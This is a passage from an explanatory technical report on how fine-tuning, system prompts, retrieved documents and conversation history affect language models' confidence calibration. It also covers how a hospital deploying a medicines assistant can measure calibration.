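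Token probabilities tended to rise as training went on, even for outputs whose quality had fallen, possibly because they partly measure how familiar a text is. On passage questions and maths, confidence was slightly higher for items that resembled the training data. An assistant fine-tuned on clinical notes might give "10 mg twice daily" a high score because the phrase is common in the notes, even though the dose is wrong for the patient. The study also reports that scores based on agreement among samples drifted towards underconfidence. This finding is less secure because the study's example, a measure of how much samples vary, is one of the scores that appear to be reversed.

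### Languages missing from the training data

Research on multilingual models measures calibration in the strict sense, and its results are clearer. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small open models on public instruction datasets, then tested them on GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. Averaged across the languages, Gemma 2 2B's ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.317 with one dataset and to 0.185 with another. Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 0.023 to about 0.07 with either dataset.

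Fine-tuning raised the models' confidence, but not their accuracy, on questions in Yoruba, a West African language that was not in the tuning data. A vendor that fine-tuned and tested a model in English would not notice this, but it could affect a hospital whose staff or patients type in other languages.

On MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages, however, fine-tuning improved Mistral 7B's calibration. Its ECE fell from 0.150 to about 0.13, while its accuracy rose from 24% to between 28% and 31%.

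Huang and colleagues prevented most of the damage with label smoothing. Ordinary training pushes the model towards a probability of 1 for each token in the approved reply. Label smoothing sets a slightly lower target and spreads the remainder evenly over all possible tokens. When they spread 10% of the target this way, Gemma's ECE fell from 0.317 to 0.044 and its accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points. The method required no training data in the extra languages.

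### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Many vendors don't retrain all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to some of the matrices that hold them:

new matrix = W + α × A × B

W is the original matrix, α is a fixed scaling factor, and A and B are two narrow matrices that training adjusts. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, full fine-tuning changes 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 8, A has 8 columns and B has 8 rows, so LoRA trains only 12,288. The evidence is mixed on whether LoRA damages calibration less than full fine-tuning does.

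*HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa, an older model for classifying text. LoRA had the lower ECE on a task that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (0.036 compared with 0.072). Full fine-tuning had the lower ECE on sentiment (0.035 compared with 0.046) and on whether one sentence follows from another (0.104 compared with 0.124). These two differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs of full fine-tuning, so only the result in LoRA's favour is reasonably secure.

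In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Steele (2026) studied sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled, often with considerable disagreement. The models' average confidence in their chosen label was 0.96 after full fine-tuning and 0.76 after LoRA. The 0.96 looks too high for sentences whose meaning people dispute, but showing a calibration error would require the matching accuracies. Steele also used the same learning rate for both methods, so the LoRA models may have been less confident because they had learned less. Neither study tested a large chat model, so a vendor can't assume that LoRA will preserve the developer's calibration.

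### Training on confidence itself

Developers and vendors can also train a model to give better confidence scores. This requires a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the stated confidence equals the actual chance of being right. Statisticians call such a penalty a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is one. If an answer has a chance η of being right and the model states p, the expected penalty is:

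η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the penalty is lowest when p equals η. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, without squaring, it would average 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so training on it would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

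*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the Brier score to confidence that a model writes as a percentage. The penalty is a weighted average of the squared errors for every number from 0 to 100, where each weight is the model's probability of writing that number after its answer. If an answer is wrong and the model has a 0.9 probability of writing 90% and a 0.1 probability of writing 20%, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.9² + 0.1 × 0.2², or 0.733. Training reduces this penalty by making lower numbers more likely. The method requires grades for the answers but no target confidence levels.

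Finlay and colleagues use the same rule as a reward in reinforcement learning. Their model outputs one confidence estimate before reasoning and another after answering. The reward compares the first estimate with the share of attempts at that question that succeed, and the second with whether that answer is correct.

Reinforcement learning can adjust only the confidence values that a model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three open models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their answers. If a model almost never states 30%, training can rarely reward it for doing so when 30% would be right. The paper's method therefore adds a supervised stage that teaches the model to use the whole scale. If a model solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, its correct answers get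 a target of 0.80 and its wrong ones 0.30, halfway between the success rate of 0.60 and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). The training set includes the same number of examples for each target.

In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled several answers from GPT-4.1-mini to each training question, measured how often answers with the same level of agreement among samples were right, and trained the model to state that figure as its confidence. They trained it through OpenAI's interface, so a vendor doesn't always need a model's weights to train it to state its confidence more accurately.

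*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called CALM, which trains models to match the answers in their data while keeping the probabilities as spread out as possible. CALM lowers confidence, so it suits overconfident models but could harm underconfident ones.

### Whether the gains carry over to new subjects

These methods would be of limited use to a hospital if they worked only on the kinds of questions used in training. The table shows some of the best and worst results on other kinds of questions.

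| Study and model | Trained on | Tested on | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Multi-step factual questions | TriviaQA | 0.190 | 0.039 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Multi-step factual questions | School maths | 0.131 | 0.130 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B model | Maths | GPQA | 0.248 | 0.025 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B model | Maths | SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions | 0.887 | 0.399 |
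| Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini | Exams, maths and trivia | Medical questions | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini | Exams, maths and trivia | TruthfulQA, a set of common misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Jin and colleagues, Vicuna 7B with CALM | General instructions | Multiple-choice exams | 0.058 | 0.038 |
| Jin and colleagues, Vicuna 7B with a rival method | General instructions | Multiple-choice exams | 0.058 | 0.175 |

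Most of the large gains came where the model had been badly overconfident, because almost any training that lowers confidence helps there. Where the ECE was already around 0.10 or below, there was little to gain, and the same kind of training could make the model underconfident. This may be why GPT-4.1-mini's ECE rose on TruthfulQA. Before training, its ECE was between 0.41 and 0.75 on the three training subjects, so it had to learn to state much lower confidence. However, the rise on TruthfulQA was not statistically significant, and the model's AUROC there improved from 0.67 to 0.73.

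The rival method in the table, calibration-aware fine-tuning, fits the same pattern. It reduced the ECE of Mistral 7B, which started at 0.335, but left Vicuna 7B and Olmo 2 7B worse calibrated. CALM improved the calibration of all four models in that test, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%.

Label smoothing worked well for Huang and colleagues but failed badly when Jin and colleagues trained on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA. The calibration error, based on agreement among samples, rose from 0.051 to 0.917 for Llama and from 0.142 to 1.000 for Vicuna. An error of 1.000 means Vicuna gave the same wrong answer to each question in every sample, so the training probably damaged its answers as well as its confidence. Vendors should therefore not treat label smoothing as a safe default.

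Fine-tuning also improves calibration less when the new questions are much harder. The model that Finlay and colleagues trained answered 82% of new maths problems correctly but only 5% of SimpleQA questions. Its ECE of 0.399 on SimpleQA means that its average confidence was about 45%, which is far below its original near-certainty but still about 40 points too high.

Training can also produce a low ECE when a model's confidence barely distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues tested another method that asks for confidence only before the model reasons. On maths, it reduced the 30-billion-parameter model's ECE to 0.023, almost as low as CALIBER's 0.022. But the AUROC was 0.508, so the model had learned little more than its average success rate in maths. On SimpleQA, where that average no longer applied, the ECE was 0.756. With CALIBER, the AUROC on maths was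 0.797, and the model's confidence adapted much better to the new subjects. A vendor who saw only the maths ECEs would have had no reason to prefer CALIBER.

Used alone after training on maths, the supervised stage designed by Wang and colleagues reduced the average ECE on eight general question sets from 0.469 to 0.255, but the AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. The scores were closer to the right level on average but less useful for deciding which answers to check. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards improved both measures, giving an ECE of 0.182 and an AUROC of 0.713. The ECE on these unfamiliar subjects was still about twice the 0.086 measured on maths with the same combination.

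The effect of fine-tuning on calibration also depends on the kind of uncertainty a task involves. *Confidence is Not Universal*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, divides tasks into those that depend mainly on reasoning and those that depend mainly on finding or copying information. Confidence training on one group carried over to other tasks in that group, but made both calibration and accuracy worse on the other group. Performance across the groups recovered when the researchers trained the model to treat uncertainty about its reasoning separately from uncertainty about where the evidence is.

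This result seems to conflict with the gains Finlay and colleagues found when they moved from maths to trivia, but both may hold, because recalling a fact from training is different from finding it in a document. The hospital's assistant has to find information as well as reason, so training it only on calculations could leave it well calibrated about the arithmetic but overconfident that it had found the right page of the medicines list.

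Steyvers and colleagues found a similar limit in a simpler setting. They trained GPT-4.1-mini either to state its confidence in one answer or to say which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Training on one task did not reliably improve performance on the other. Training on both produced an ECE of 0.15 on medical and legal questions, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 respectively after training on single answers alone. Varied training therefore helps, but an ECE of 0.15 is still too large for a hospital to treat a score of 0.80 as an 80% chance that the answer is correct.

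### What to measure again after each training run

An integrator that checks only accuracy can miss a serious change in calibration. Suppose the vendor tests its assistant on 1,000 questions about medicines before and after fine-tuning, with a confidence threshold of 0.80.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in total | 200 | 160 |
| Answers displayed | 600 | 850 |
| Wrong answers displayed | 30 | 85 |
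| Error rate among displayed answers | 5% | 10% |

The model has become more accurate, but nurses now see almost three times as many wrong answers because more of them clear the threshold. To catch this, the vendor should run the old and new versions on the same graded questions after each training run and compare:

- the share of answers that clear the threshold, and how many of those are wrong
- mean confidence minus accuracy
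- AUROC
- the same figures for each language and major type of question in use, including those missing from the training data.

The vendor needs to test the exact version it will release, with the chat template and confidence signal that the product uses. If the product uses two signals, such as token confidence and a stated percentage, the vendor needs to test each separately, because training can affect them differently. The vendor also has to refit any recalibration map or threshold that was fitted to the old version's scores.

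If the training was meant to improve confidence, some test questions must come from subjects it didn't cover. The vendor should also repeat the whole comparison when the developer replaces the underlying model, even if the vendor's training data and settings stay the same.

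## What system prompts, retrieved documents and long conversations do to calibration

A vendor that tests its fine-tuned model with a short test prompt still hasn't tested the product as nurses use it. When a nurse types a question into the medicines assistant, the model also receives the vendor's system prompt, pages from the medicines list and the earlier turns of the conversation. All of this text affects both token confidence and the percentage the model writes, so the score can change even when the answer stays the same.

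### One answer scored in several contexts

A new prompt usually changes some of the answers as well as the scores, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change in calibration. Kim and Kang avoided this problem by keeping the answers fixed. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions from four datasets, for 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model wrote a short guess and the probability that it was correct. The researchers graded each guess once, then placed it after different texts and calculated its token confidence each time.

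The table shows averages over the 20 combinations.

| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| The same, plus an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The full prompt that produced the answers, which also asks for a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

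Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Moving "Answer:" from one turn to the other made little difference. The instruction probably mattered because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, and the instruction shifts probability from the full sentence to the short answer.

The rise in AUROC means the new context also changed which answers scored highest. In all 20 combinations, token confidence ranked the answers better when measured after the prompt that had produced them than after the bare question.

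Confidence rose partly because each answer was the model's preferred one under the full prompt, so it was bound to score well there. To check this, Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers using only the short-guess instruction. The two sets had almost the same average score after the bare question, but the first set scored 0.187 higher under the full prompt. However, the second set also had a much higher AUROC under its own prompt (0.775) than after the bare question (0.573). A vendor that calculates token confidence in a separate call, with a shorter prompt than the one that produced the answer, is therefore likely to get a less useful score.

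Adding a request for a probability to an otherwise unchanged prompt raised mean token confidence from 0.663 to 0.732 but left AUROC almost the same. If a vendor set a threshold on token confidence and later added a line asking the model how sure it is, more answers could pass the threshold even though none of them had improved.

Between the bare question and the full prompt, the expected calibration error (ECE) of token confidence changed by an average of 0.287 across the 20 combinations. It rose in some and fell in others, so the overall average barely moved, from 0.309 to 0.308. Mean confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, but above accuracy in all 20 under the full prompt. A fixed confidence threshold would therefore have been too strict after the bare question and too permissive under the full prompt.

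A recalibration map solves the problem only if it is fitted in the right context. Kim and Kang tried Platt scaling and isotonic regression, a more flexible method that requires only that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score. The table shows the resulting Brier scores.

| Map fitted in → used in | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question → bare question | 0.196 | 0.200 |
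| Full prompt → bare question | 0.320 | 0.328 |
| Full prompt → full prompt | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Bare question → full prompt | 0.319 | 0.219 |

Three of the four transferred maps did worse than a constant confidence of 50%, which would score 0.25. The questions, answers and model were the same, so these failures can't be due to differences in the questions, as they can be in transfers between subjects.

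Larger models showed the same sensitivity. For Qwen2.5-72B, the ECE changed by 0.337 on average between the two contexts. The effect was weaker in base models. It was also weaker on multiple-choice questions, probably because both prompts already asked for a single letter. On those questions, the ECE changed by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it changed by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other. A developer's multiple-choice test can therefore make token confidence look less dependent on the prompt than it will be for typed questions.

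### How examples, tone and persona change a stated percentage

A verbalized confidence score is part of the model's reply, so anything that affects how the model writes can affect the score. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and varied the example scores in the prompt. When two worked examples had the same score, the models' scores bunched together and carried less information about individual answers. Very high example scores pushed the models towards 8, 9 and 10. A vendor that uses "Confidence: 95%" to illustrate its output format may therefore be raising the scores it relies on.

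The same researchers placed short remarks before the questions in eight tasks and tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Remark before the task | Mean stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism of the model's earlier answers | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise for its earlier answers | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Something irrelevant, such as a chat with a toaster | 8.65 | 0.18 |
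| A request to match its internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Praise raised confidence most, but criticism and nonsense raised it too. Asking the model to match its internal probabilities made no significant difference, so a vendor can't expect to fix overconfidence with such an instruction.

These changes amount to only 2 to 4 points on a scale of 100, but they can affect which answers clear a threshold, because models' confidence scores tend to be round numbers. An average rise of 0.4 could mean that four answers in ten went up by a whole point, and any that went from 7 to 8 would clear the hospital's threshold.

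The experiment doesn't show how much calibration worsened, because it compared stated confidence with token confidence, which can itself be wrong, rather than with the share of correct answers. The three models also appear to be base versions, which may respond to praise and criticism differently from the post-trained models in products.

Vendors often begin a system prompt by giving the model a role. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) wrote ten personas, one for a high and one for a low level of each of the Big Five personality traits. They gave these to five models, including the commercial GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model graded how well passages answered search queries, then gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each grade.

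The highly conscientious persona, which was organised, reliable and meticulous, is probably closest to what a vendor would write for a medicines assistant. It made the models confident when they were right but left them too confident when they were wrong. The persona with low conscientiousness, which disliked schedules and put tasks off, best balanced high confidence in right answers with low confidence in wrong ones.

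That result is a poor reason to give a medical assistant a careless persona, because the measure rewards underconfidence. It combines the mean confidence in right answers, R, with one minus the mean confidence in wrong answers, W:

balance = 2 × R × W ÷ (R + W)

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and always states 70%. It is perfectly calibrated, and its balance is 2 × 0.70 × 0.30, or 0.42. If it always stated 50%, it would be underconfident by 20 points, but its balance would rise to 0.50. The careless persona may have done well only because it lowered the models' stated confidence in all their answers.

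The personas also changed the grades. With one version of the prompt, a blunt, sceptical persona raised DeepSeek-v3's agreement with human graders from 0.275 to 0.308 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A persona can therefore affect calibration by changing the answers as well as the confidence, so a vendor that changes the role in its system prompt has to check both.

### Why some studies find that wording hardly matters

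Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found that rewording the instruction barely changed most confidence scores. They tested ten wordings, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", on 11 models, including GPT-4o. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the confidence scores across the wordings that led to equivalent answers. They averaged this over all questions and subtracted the average from 1, so a result of 1 means the wording made no difference to the scores.

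On two of the datasets, the ten confidence methods tested scored between 0.89 and 0.99. Verbalized confidence scored 0.99 and 0.98, which means that a typical stated percentage varied by only one or two points. Confidence based on the probability of the whole answer varied by five or six points. That small a change can still move an answer from 0.82 to 0.77, which would send it to the pharmacist's queue instead of the nurse's screen.

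This does not necessarily contradict the large shifts that Kim and Kang measured, because the two studies changed different things. All the wordings that Xia and colleagues used asked for a short answer and nothing else. Adding an instruction of that kind caused most of the shift in Kim and Kang's experiment. Moving from the bare question to the full prompt changed the ECE by 0.287 on average, compared with 0.113 when the starting prompt already included that instruction. A vendor can probably rephrase an instruction without much effect on the scores, but adding or removing one is riskier.

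A confidence score can also be stable because it responds to very little. A model that wrote "90%" after every answer would pass any test of stability. On PopQA, where these models were often wrong, verbalized confidence was almost unaffected by wording but had an ECE of 0.61. Verbalized confidence also hardly changed when the answer did. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and found that, on average, the difference in stated confidence between answers with different meanings was within 7 points of the difference between answers with the same meaning.

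Some tests of stability can miss a change in level. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, checked how GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to different confidence prompts on 100 questions and reports high consistency. If researchers measure consistency by correlation, even a perfect result can hide a large shift, as in this invented example:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Displayed at 0.80 |
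|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Second wording | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1 |

The correlation between the two rows is exactly 1, and AUROC would be the same for both. But the second wording lowers every score by 15 points, so at most one set of scores can be calibrated. A vendor that cites a high correlation between prompts should also give the mean score under each.

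### From research prompts to a vendor's system prompt

The prompts in these experiments were much simpler than those in most products, where a vendor's system prompt may contain several pages of rules on tone, safety, format and when to refuse. Kim and Kang tested only open models. They kept the default system prompts that come with some of these models, such as a short statement that the model is Qwen, but did not vary them. The studies of wording and persona included GPT-4o, but the researchers gave it short instructions or a paragraph about personality.

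The available results don't show whether such a prompt would raise or lower the scores. Rules that don't affect whether the dose is right could still change token confidence. Requiring brief answers would probably raise it. Requiring every answer to include advice to check with a pharmacist might lower it, because the model can phrase that advice in many ways and the extra words count towards the average.

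Stated percentages may be less sensitive to such rules. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues warned GPT-5 that clinical details might be missing, its mean confidence stayed at about 80%. But such a warning is only one kind of addition to the prompt, and they tested it on multiple-choice questions.

### What retrieved documents do to confidence

Many products search a collection of documents and give the model the best matches along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A model given the right page should answer correctly more often, but its calibration improves only if its confidence depends on how useful the page is.

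Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions. For each question, a search program retrieved three Wikipedia passages, and the model gave an answer and a stated confidence. The models' average ECE ranged from 0.409 to 0.583. ECE was lowest on yes-or-no questions (0.167 to 0.270) and highest on Bamboogle (0.566 to 0.760), whose questions require several facts.

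The search program also affected calibration. Replacing BM25, which matches keywords, with Contriever, which uses a neural network to compare meanings, raised the average ECE of all four models, with the largest increase from 0.438 to 0.489. A vendor that changes its search program should therefore check calibration again, even if the model and prompt stay the same.

The main results include no test of the same models without documents, so these figures don't show that retrieval made calibration worse. Small models may be just as overconfident on these questions when they answer from memory.

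A second experiment gives better evidence about what the documents do. Liu and colleagues gave two of the models one passage that supported the right answer, then added two more passages of a single kind, written by another AI model:

- Contradictory passages supported a wrong answer. The ECE rose more than with any other kind, but the models' mean confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone.
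- Related passages were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. Confidence rose, and so did the ECE.
- Irrelevant passages had nothing to do with the question. Confidence rose again, and it became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers report that with contradictory passages, ECE rose by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other. Elsewhere they use percentages for both relative changes and percentage points, so these figures could be either.

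The hospital's collection could realistically contain contradictory pages, such as the current page for a drug and an old one with a higher maximum dose. Suppose the assistant states 90% confidence whether it retrieves only the current page or both, but is right 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. If it retrieves both pages for one question in ten, its overall accuracy is 87%, so it looks overconfident by just 3 points even though it is overconfident by 30 points on the questions with conflicting pages.

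Liu and colleagues argue that when the search finds nothing useful, a model should answer from memory, with the confidence it would have had without any documents. They trained models to follow this rule and included such cases in their tests. Using the trained models' responses in place of the originals in these cases alone lowered the overall ECE. This suggests that the original models were poorly calibrated when they had no helpful passage, though it doesn't show how poorly.

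The full set of rules also requires the model to ignore irrelevant passages and to fall back on memory when passages contradict each other. The researchers put the rules in the prompt and, separately, fine-tuned the models on about 2,000 examples that followed the rules. The table lists ECE and then AUROC, averaged over the four question sets, with three passages for each question.

| Model | Plain prompt | Rules in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
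|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 / 0.605 | 0.314 / 0.667 | 0.266 / 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 / 0.730 | 0.323 / 0.697 | 0.264 / 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 / 0.657 | 0.373 / 0.615 | 0.311 / 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 / 0.654 | 0.388 / 0.571 | 0.344 / 0.723 |

Putting the rules in the prompt lowered the ECE of all four models, but it also lowered the AUROC of three. Fine-tuning improved both measures for every model, though the ECE was still 0.26 or more.

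The rule about contradictions would also be bad for the hospital, because if the old and new pages disagree about a dose, the model's memory may well match the old page. The assistant should pass these questions to the pharmacist, however confident it is.

### Web search in commercial models

Some commercial models can decide when to search the web. Kale tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 783 factual questions, with search switched off and then on. All the answers predated the end of the models' training, so the models could in principle have known them. Search raised accuracy for all four, from 75.5% to 90.7% for GPT-5 and from 73.1% to 86.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reported expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kale concludes that search makes models overconfident.

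The published figures don't support that conclusion. A model that is right 90.7% of the time can be overconfident by at most 9.3 points on average, even if it always states 100%, so an ECE of 0.17 would require a good deal of underconfidence. GPT-5's reported Brier score of 0.29 is also hard to reconcile with that accuracy, since stating 100% every time would give 0.093. The counts of right and wrong answers don't agree either. In one breakdown, GPT-5 gets 418 questions wrong without search, but an accuracy of 75.5% on 783 questions leaves only about 192 wrong.

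The gain in accuracy from search is plausible, but a deployer couldn't rely on it until someone repeated the calibration test. Confidence may not rise by the same amount as accuracy, so the gain is a reason not to reuse a calibration figure measured without search.

### Drift over a long conversation

Earlier turns of a conversation also come before the answer, so they could change the scores in the same ways as a system prompt or a retrieved page. A nurse may thank the assistant, correct it or move on to another patient. By the tenth question, the model may be working from thousands of words of earlier conversation, which single-question tests don't include.

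The evidence that calibration drifts over long conversations is weak and indirect. Kim and Kang note that they didn't test conversations of several turns. Liu and colleagues tested single questions with a few short passages and left very long contexts to later work. Measuring drift directly would require asking comparable questions at intervals, such as the first, fifth and tenth turns, and comparing the model's confidence in each answer with whether the answer was correct.

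Zhang and colleagues placed remarks before their questions, and some of these praised or criticised the model's earlier answers, which makes them the closest to a conversation. Stated confidence rose after both praise and criticism. But the model hadn't given any earlier answers, and each test had only one such remark, so the experiment can't show whether the effect grows, fades or levels off over many turns.

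The same researchers also used CoQA, a dataset in which each question follows a passage and several earlier questions and answers. They measured whether stated confidence was higher when five sampled answers agreed in meaning, which is not a measure of calibration. For ten post-trained models, the correlation averaged 0.08 on CoQA and 0.40 on TriviaQA, where the questions stand alone. This difference is consistent with conversation making stated confidence less informative, but CoQA also differs in its subject matter and the form of its answers. The researchers had also attached random confidence scores to the examples in both datasets.

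A conversation also contains the model's own earlier answers, which may affect its confidence. Kim and Kang asked models to rate their confidence in various answers without telling them where the answers came from. When a model had got a question wrong, its confidence in its own wrong answer was within one point of its confidence in the correct one. Its confidence in another model's wrong answer was about 4 points lower. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears in the assistant's turn than in the user's. These results suggest that if a model gives a nurse the wrong dose and the nurse replies with the right one, the model may state more confidence in its own answer, though neither study tested such an exchange.

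The wording of the nurse's reply could matter too. When Kim and Kang gave the models two correct names for the same thing, the models' confidence was 15 points higher for the dataset's standard name than for a listed alternative. Confidence might differ similarly between a drug's brand name and its generic name.

A vendor could avoid these effects by starting a new conversation for every question, but then a nurse couldn't ask follow-up questions such as "and for a child?"

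## How to measure calibration for a specific use

The questions asked on the ward, the fine-tuning, the system prompt and the retrieved pages all affect the assistant's scores at once. The hospital can't work out their combined effect from published studies, so someone has to measure calibration on the finished product. Even in medicine, researchers rarely measure calibration. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, 2026) cites a review of 519 healthcare studies, of which 95.4% measured accuracy and only 1.2% measured calibration.

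Almost all the effort goes into choosing cases and grading answers. The calculations are quick, taking about 21 milliseconds for 1,065 answers in the worked example in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*.

### 1. Name the decision

The hospital uses the score to decide whether to display an answer or send the question to the pharmacist, so the most important figure is the error rate among answers that score 0.80 or more. If the hospital only wanted to put the most doubtful answers first in the pharmacist's queue, it would need a good AUROC and could ignore calibration. If it showed nurses the score as a percentage, the scores would have to be well calibrated across the whole range.

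Before calculating anything, the hospital should write down the threshold, how many questions its pharmacists can review, and the highest error rate it will accept among displayed answers. Many buyers compare accuracy instead, which can hide a large difference in how much human review the models need. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audit cases, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury after a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify for a 76% target with human review, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to check 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed them to check 29.6%.

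### 2. Fix the correctness rule

The rule should match the decision, as the hospital's does by requiring that a pharmacist accept the drug, dose, route and interval. The rule also has to cover refusals and questions that have no correct answer as asked. Chatrath and colleagues allow a rule to require more than a correct result, for example that the agent also cited the right evidence and followed the required procedure.

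Evaluators need to write down the correctness rule before seeing any results, because the choice of rule can decide which confidence score looks best. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight confidence methods under seven correctness rules, and their ranking changed with the rule. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that a researcher could improve a favoured method's rank by picking the rule after seeing the results.

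Long answers are the hardest to grade because they have no single right form. A common shortcut is to count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Santilli and colleagues found that one such measure gives higher scores to short answers. Confidence calculated by multiplying token probabilities is also higher for short answers, so it can appear to predict correctness when both scores only reflect length. When the researchers used answer length alone as the confidence score, it did well under word-overlap rules but came last when a language model graded the answers.

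A deployer can grade a long answer as a whole, using a list of requirements, or split it into separate claims and grade each one. The confidence score has to refer to the same unit as the grade. If an explanation contains ten independent claims, each with a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so a score of 0.97 that is calibrated for each claim would be badly overconfident for the whole explanation.

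### 3. Sample real cases

The cases should be a random sample of the questions that staff type, over a period long enough to include nights, weekends and the arrival of new doctors. A vendor's demonstration questions are unsuitable, as are cases chosen because somebody found them interesting.

A purely random sample may contain few answers of the kind that matters most. The hospital can instead sample separately at different confidence levels, as long as it weights the results afterwards. Suppose 7,000 of last month's 10,000 answers scored 0.80 or more. Pharmacists grade 200 of these and 200 of the rest, and find 188 and 120 correct. Pooling the grades gives an accuracy of 308 ÷ 400, or 77%, which is too low because low-scoring answers make up half of the sample but only 30% of the real total. The correct estimate is:

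0.7 × (188 ÷ 200) + 0.3 × (120 ÷ 200) = 0.838

This works even if the scores are badly calibrated, because they only sort the answers into groups. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro. With 200 graded answers, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when equal numbers came from each confidence level, and 2.46 points when the numbers were proportional to each level's size. Equal sampling uses too much of the grading on levels that contain few answers. A hospital that mainly wants the error rate among displayed answers can take most of its sample from those answers.

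Several questions from one conversation also tell the hospital less than the same number from separate conversations, because the assistant may make the same mistake throughout. If each conversation contributes m answers and the correlation between their outcomes is r, then:

effective number of answers = number graded ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With five answers per conversation and a correlation of 0.2 between answers in the same conversation, 100 graded answers give only about as much information as 56 independent ones. Taking one question from each conversation avoids this loss.

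### 4. Run the deployed system and record its confidence

If the assistant is already in use, the hospital can take answers and scores from its logs. Otherwise, the vendor can run the assistant on real questions without showing anyone the output. Either way, the test has to use the same model version, system prompt, search program and documents as the product. A test account without the hospital's medicines list, for example, would be a different system. The test also has to include the earlier conversation when it runs follow-up questions.

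Chatrath and colleagues note that replaying saved cases works when people review only the finished result. If a clinician can correct the system halfway through, the correction changes what happens next, so the team has to run or simulate the whole process.

It's also easy to save the wrong confidence score. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* studies Laya, a model that picks from a list of options and gives each one a probability. Its output includes the fields "answer_confidence" and "confidence". On the same 1,040 answers, the first had an ECE of 0.072 and the second 0.307, because the second measures how concentrated the probabilities are across all the options. The two fields ranked answers almost equally well, but a threshold chosen for one would be wrong for the other.

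Rounding probabilities can also make the fitted temperature unreliable. Laya's logs kept four decimal places, which turned many small probabilities into zero. For questions with eleven or more options, the fitted temperature ranged from 2.25 to 4.20, depending on the tiny value that replaced the zeros. The hospital should store the unrounded score with the answer, the date and the version of every component.

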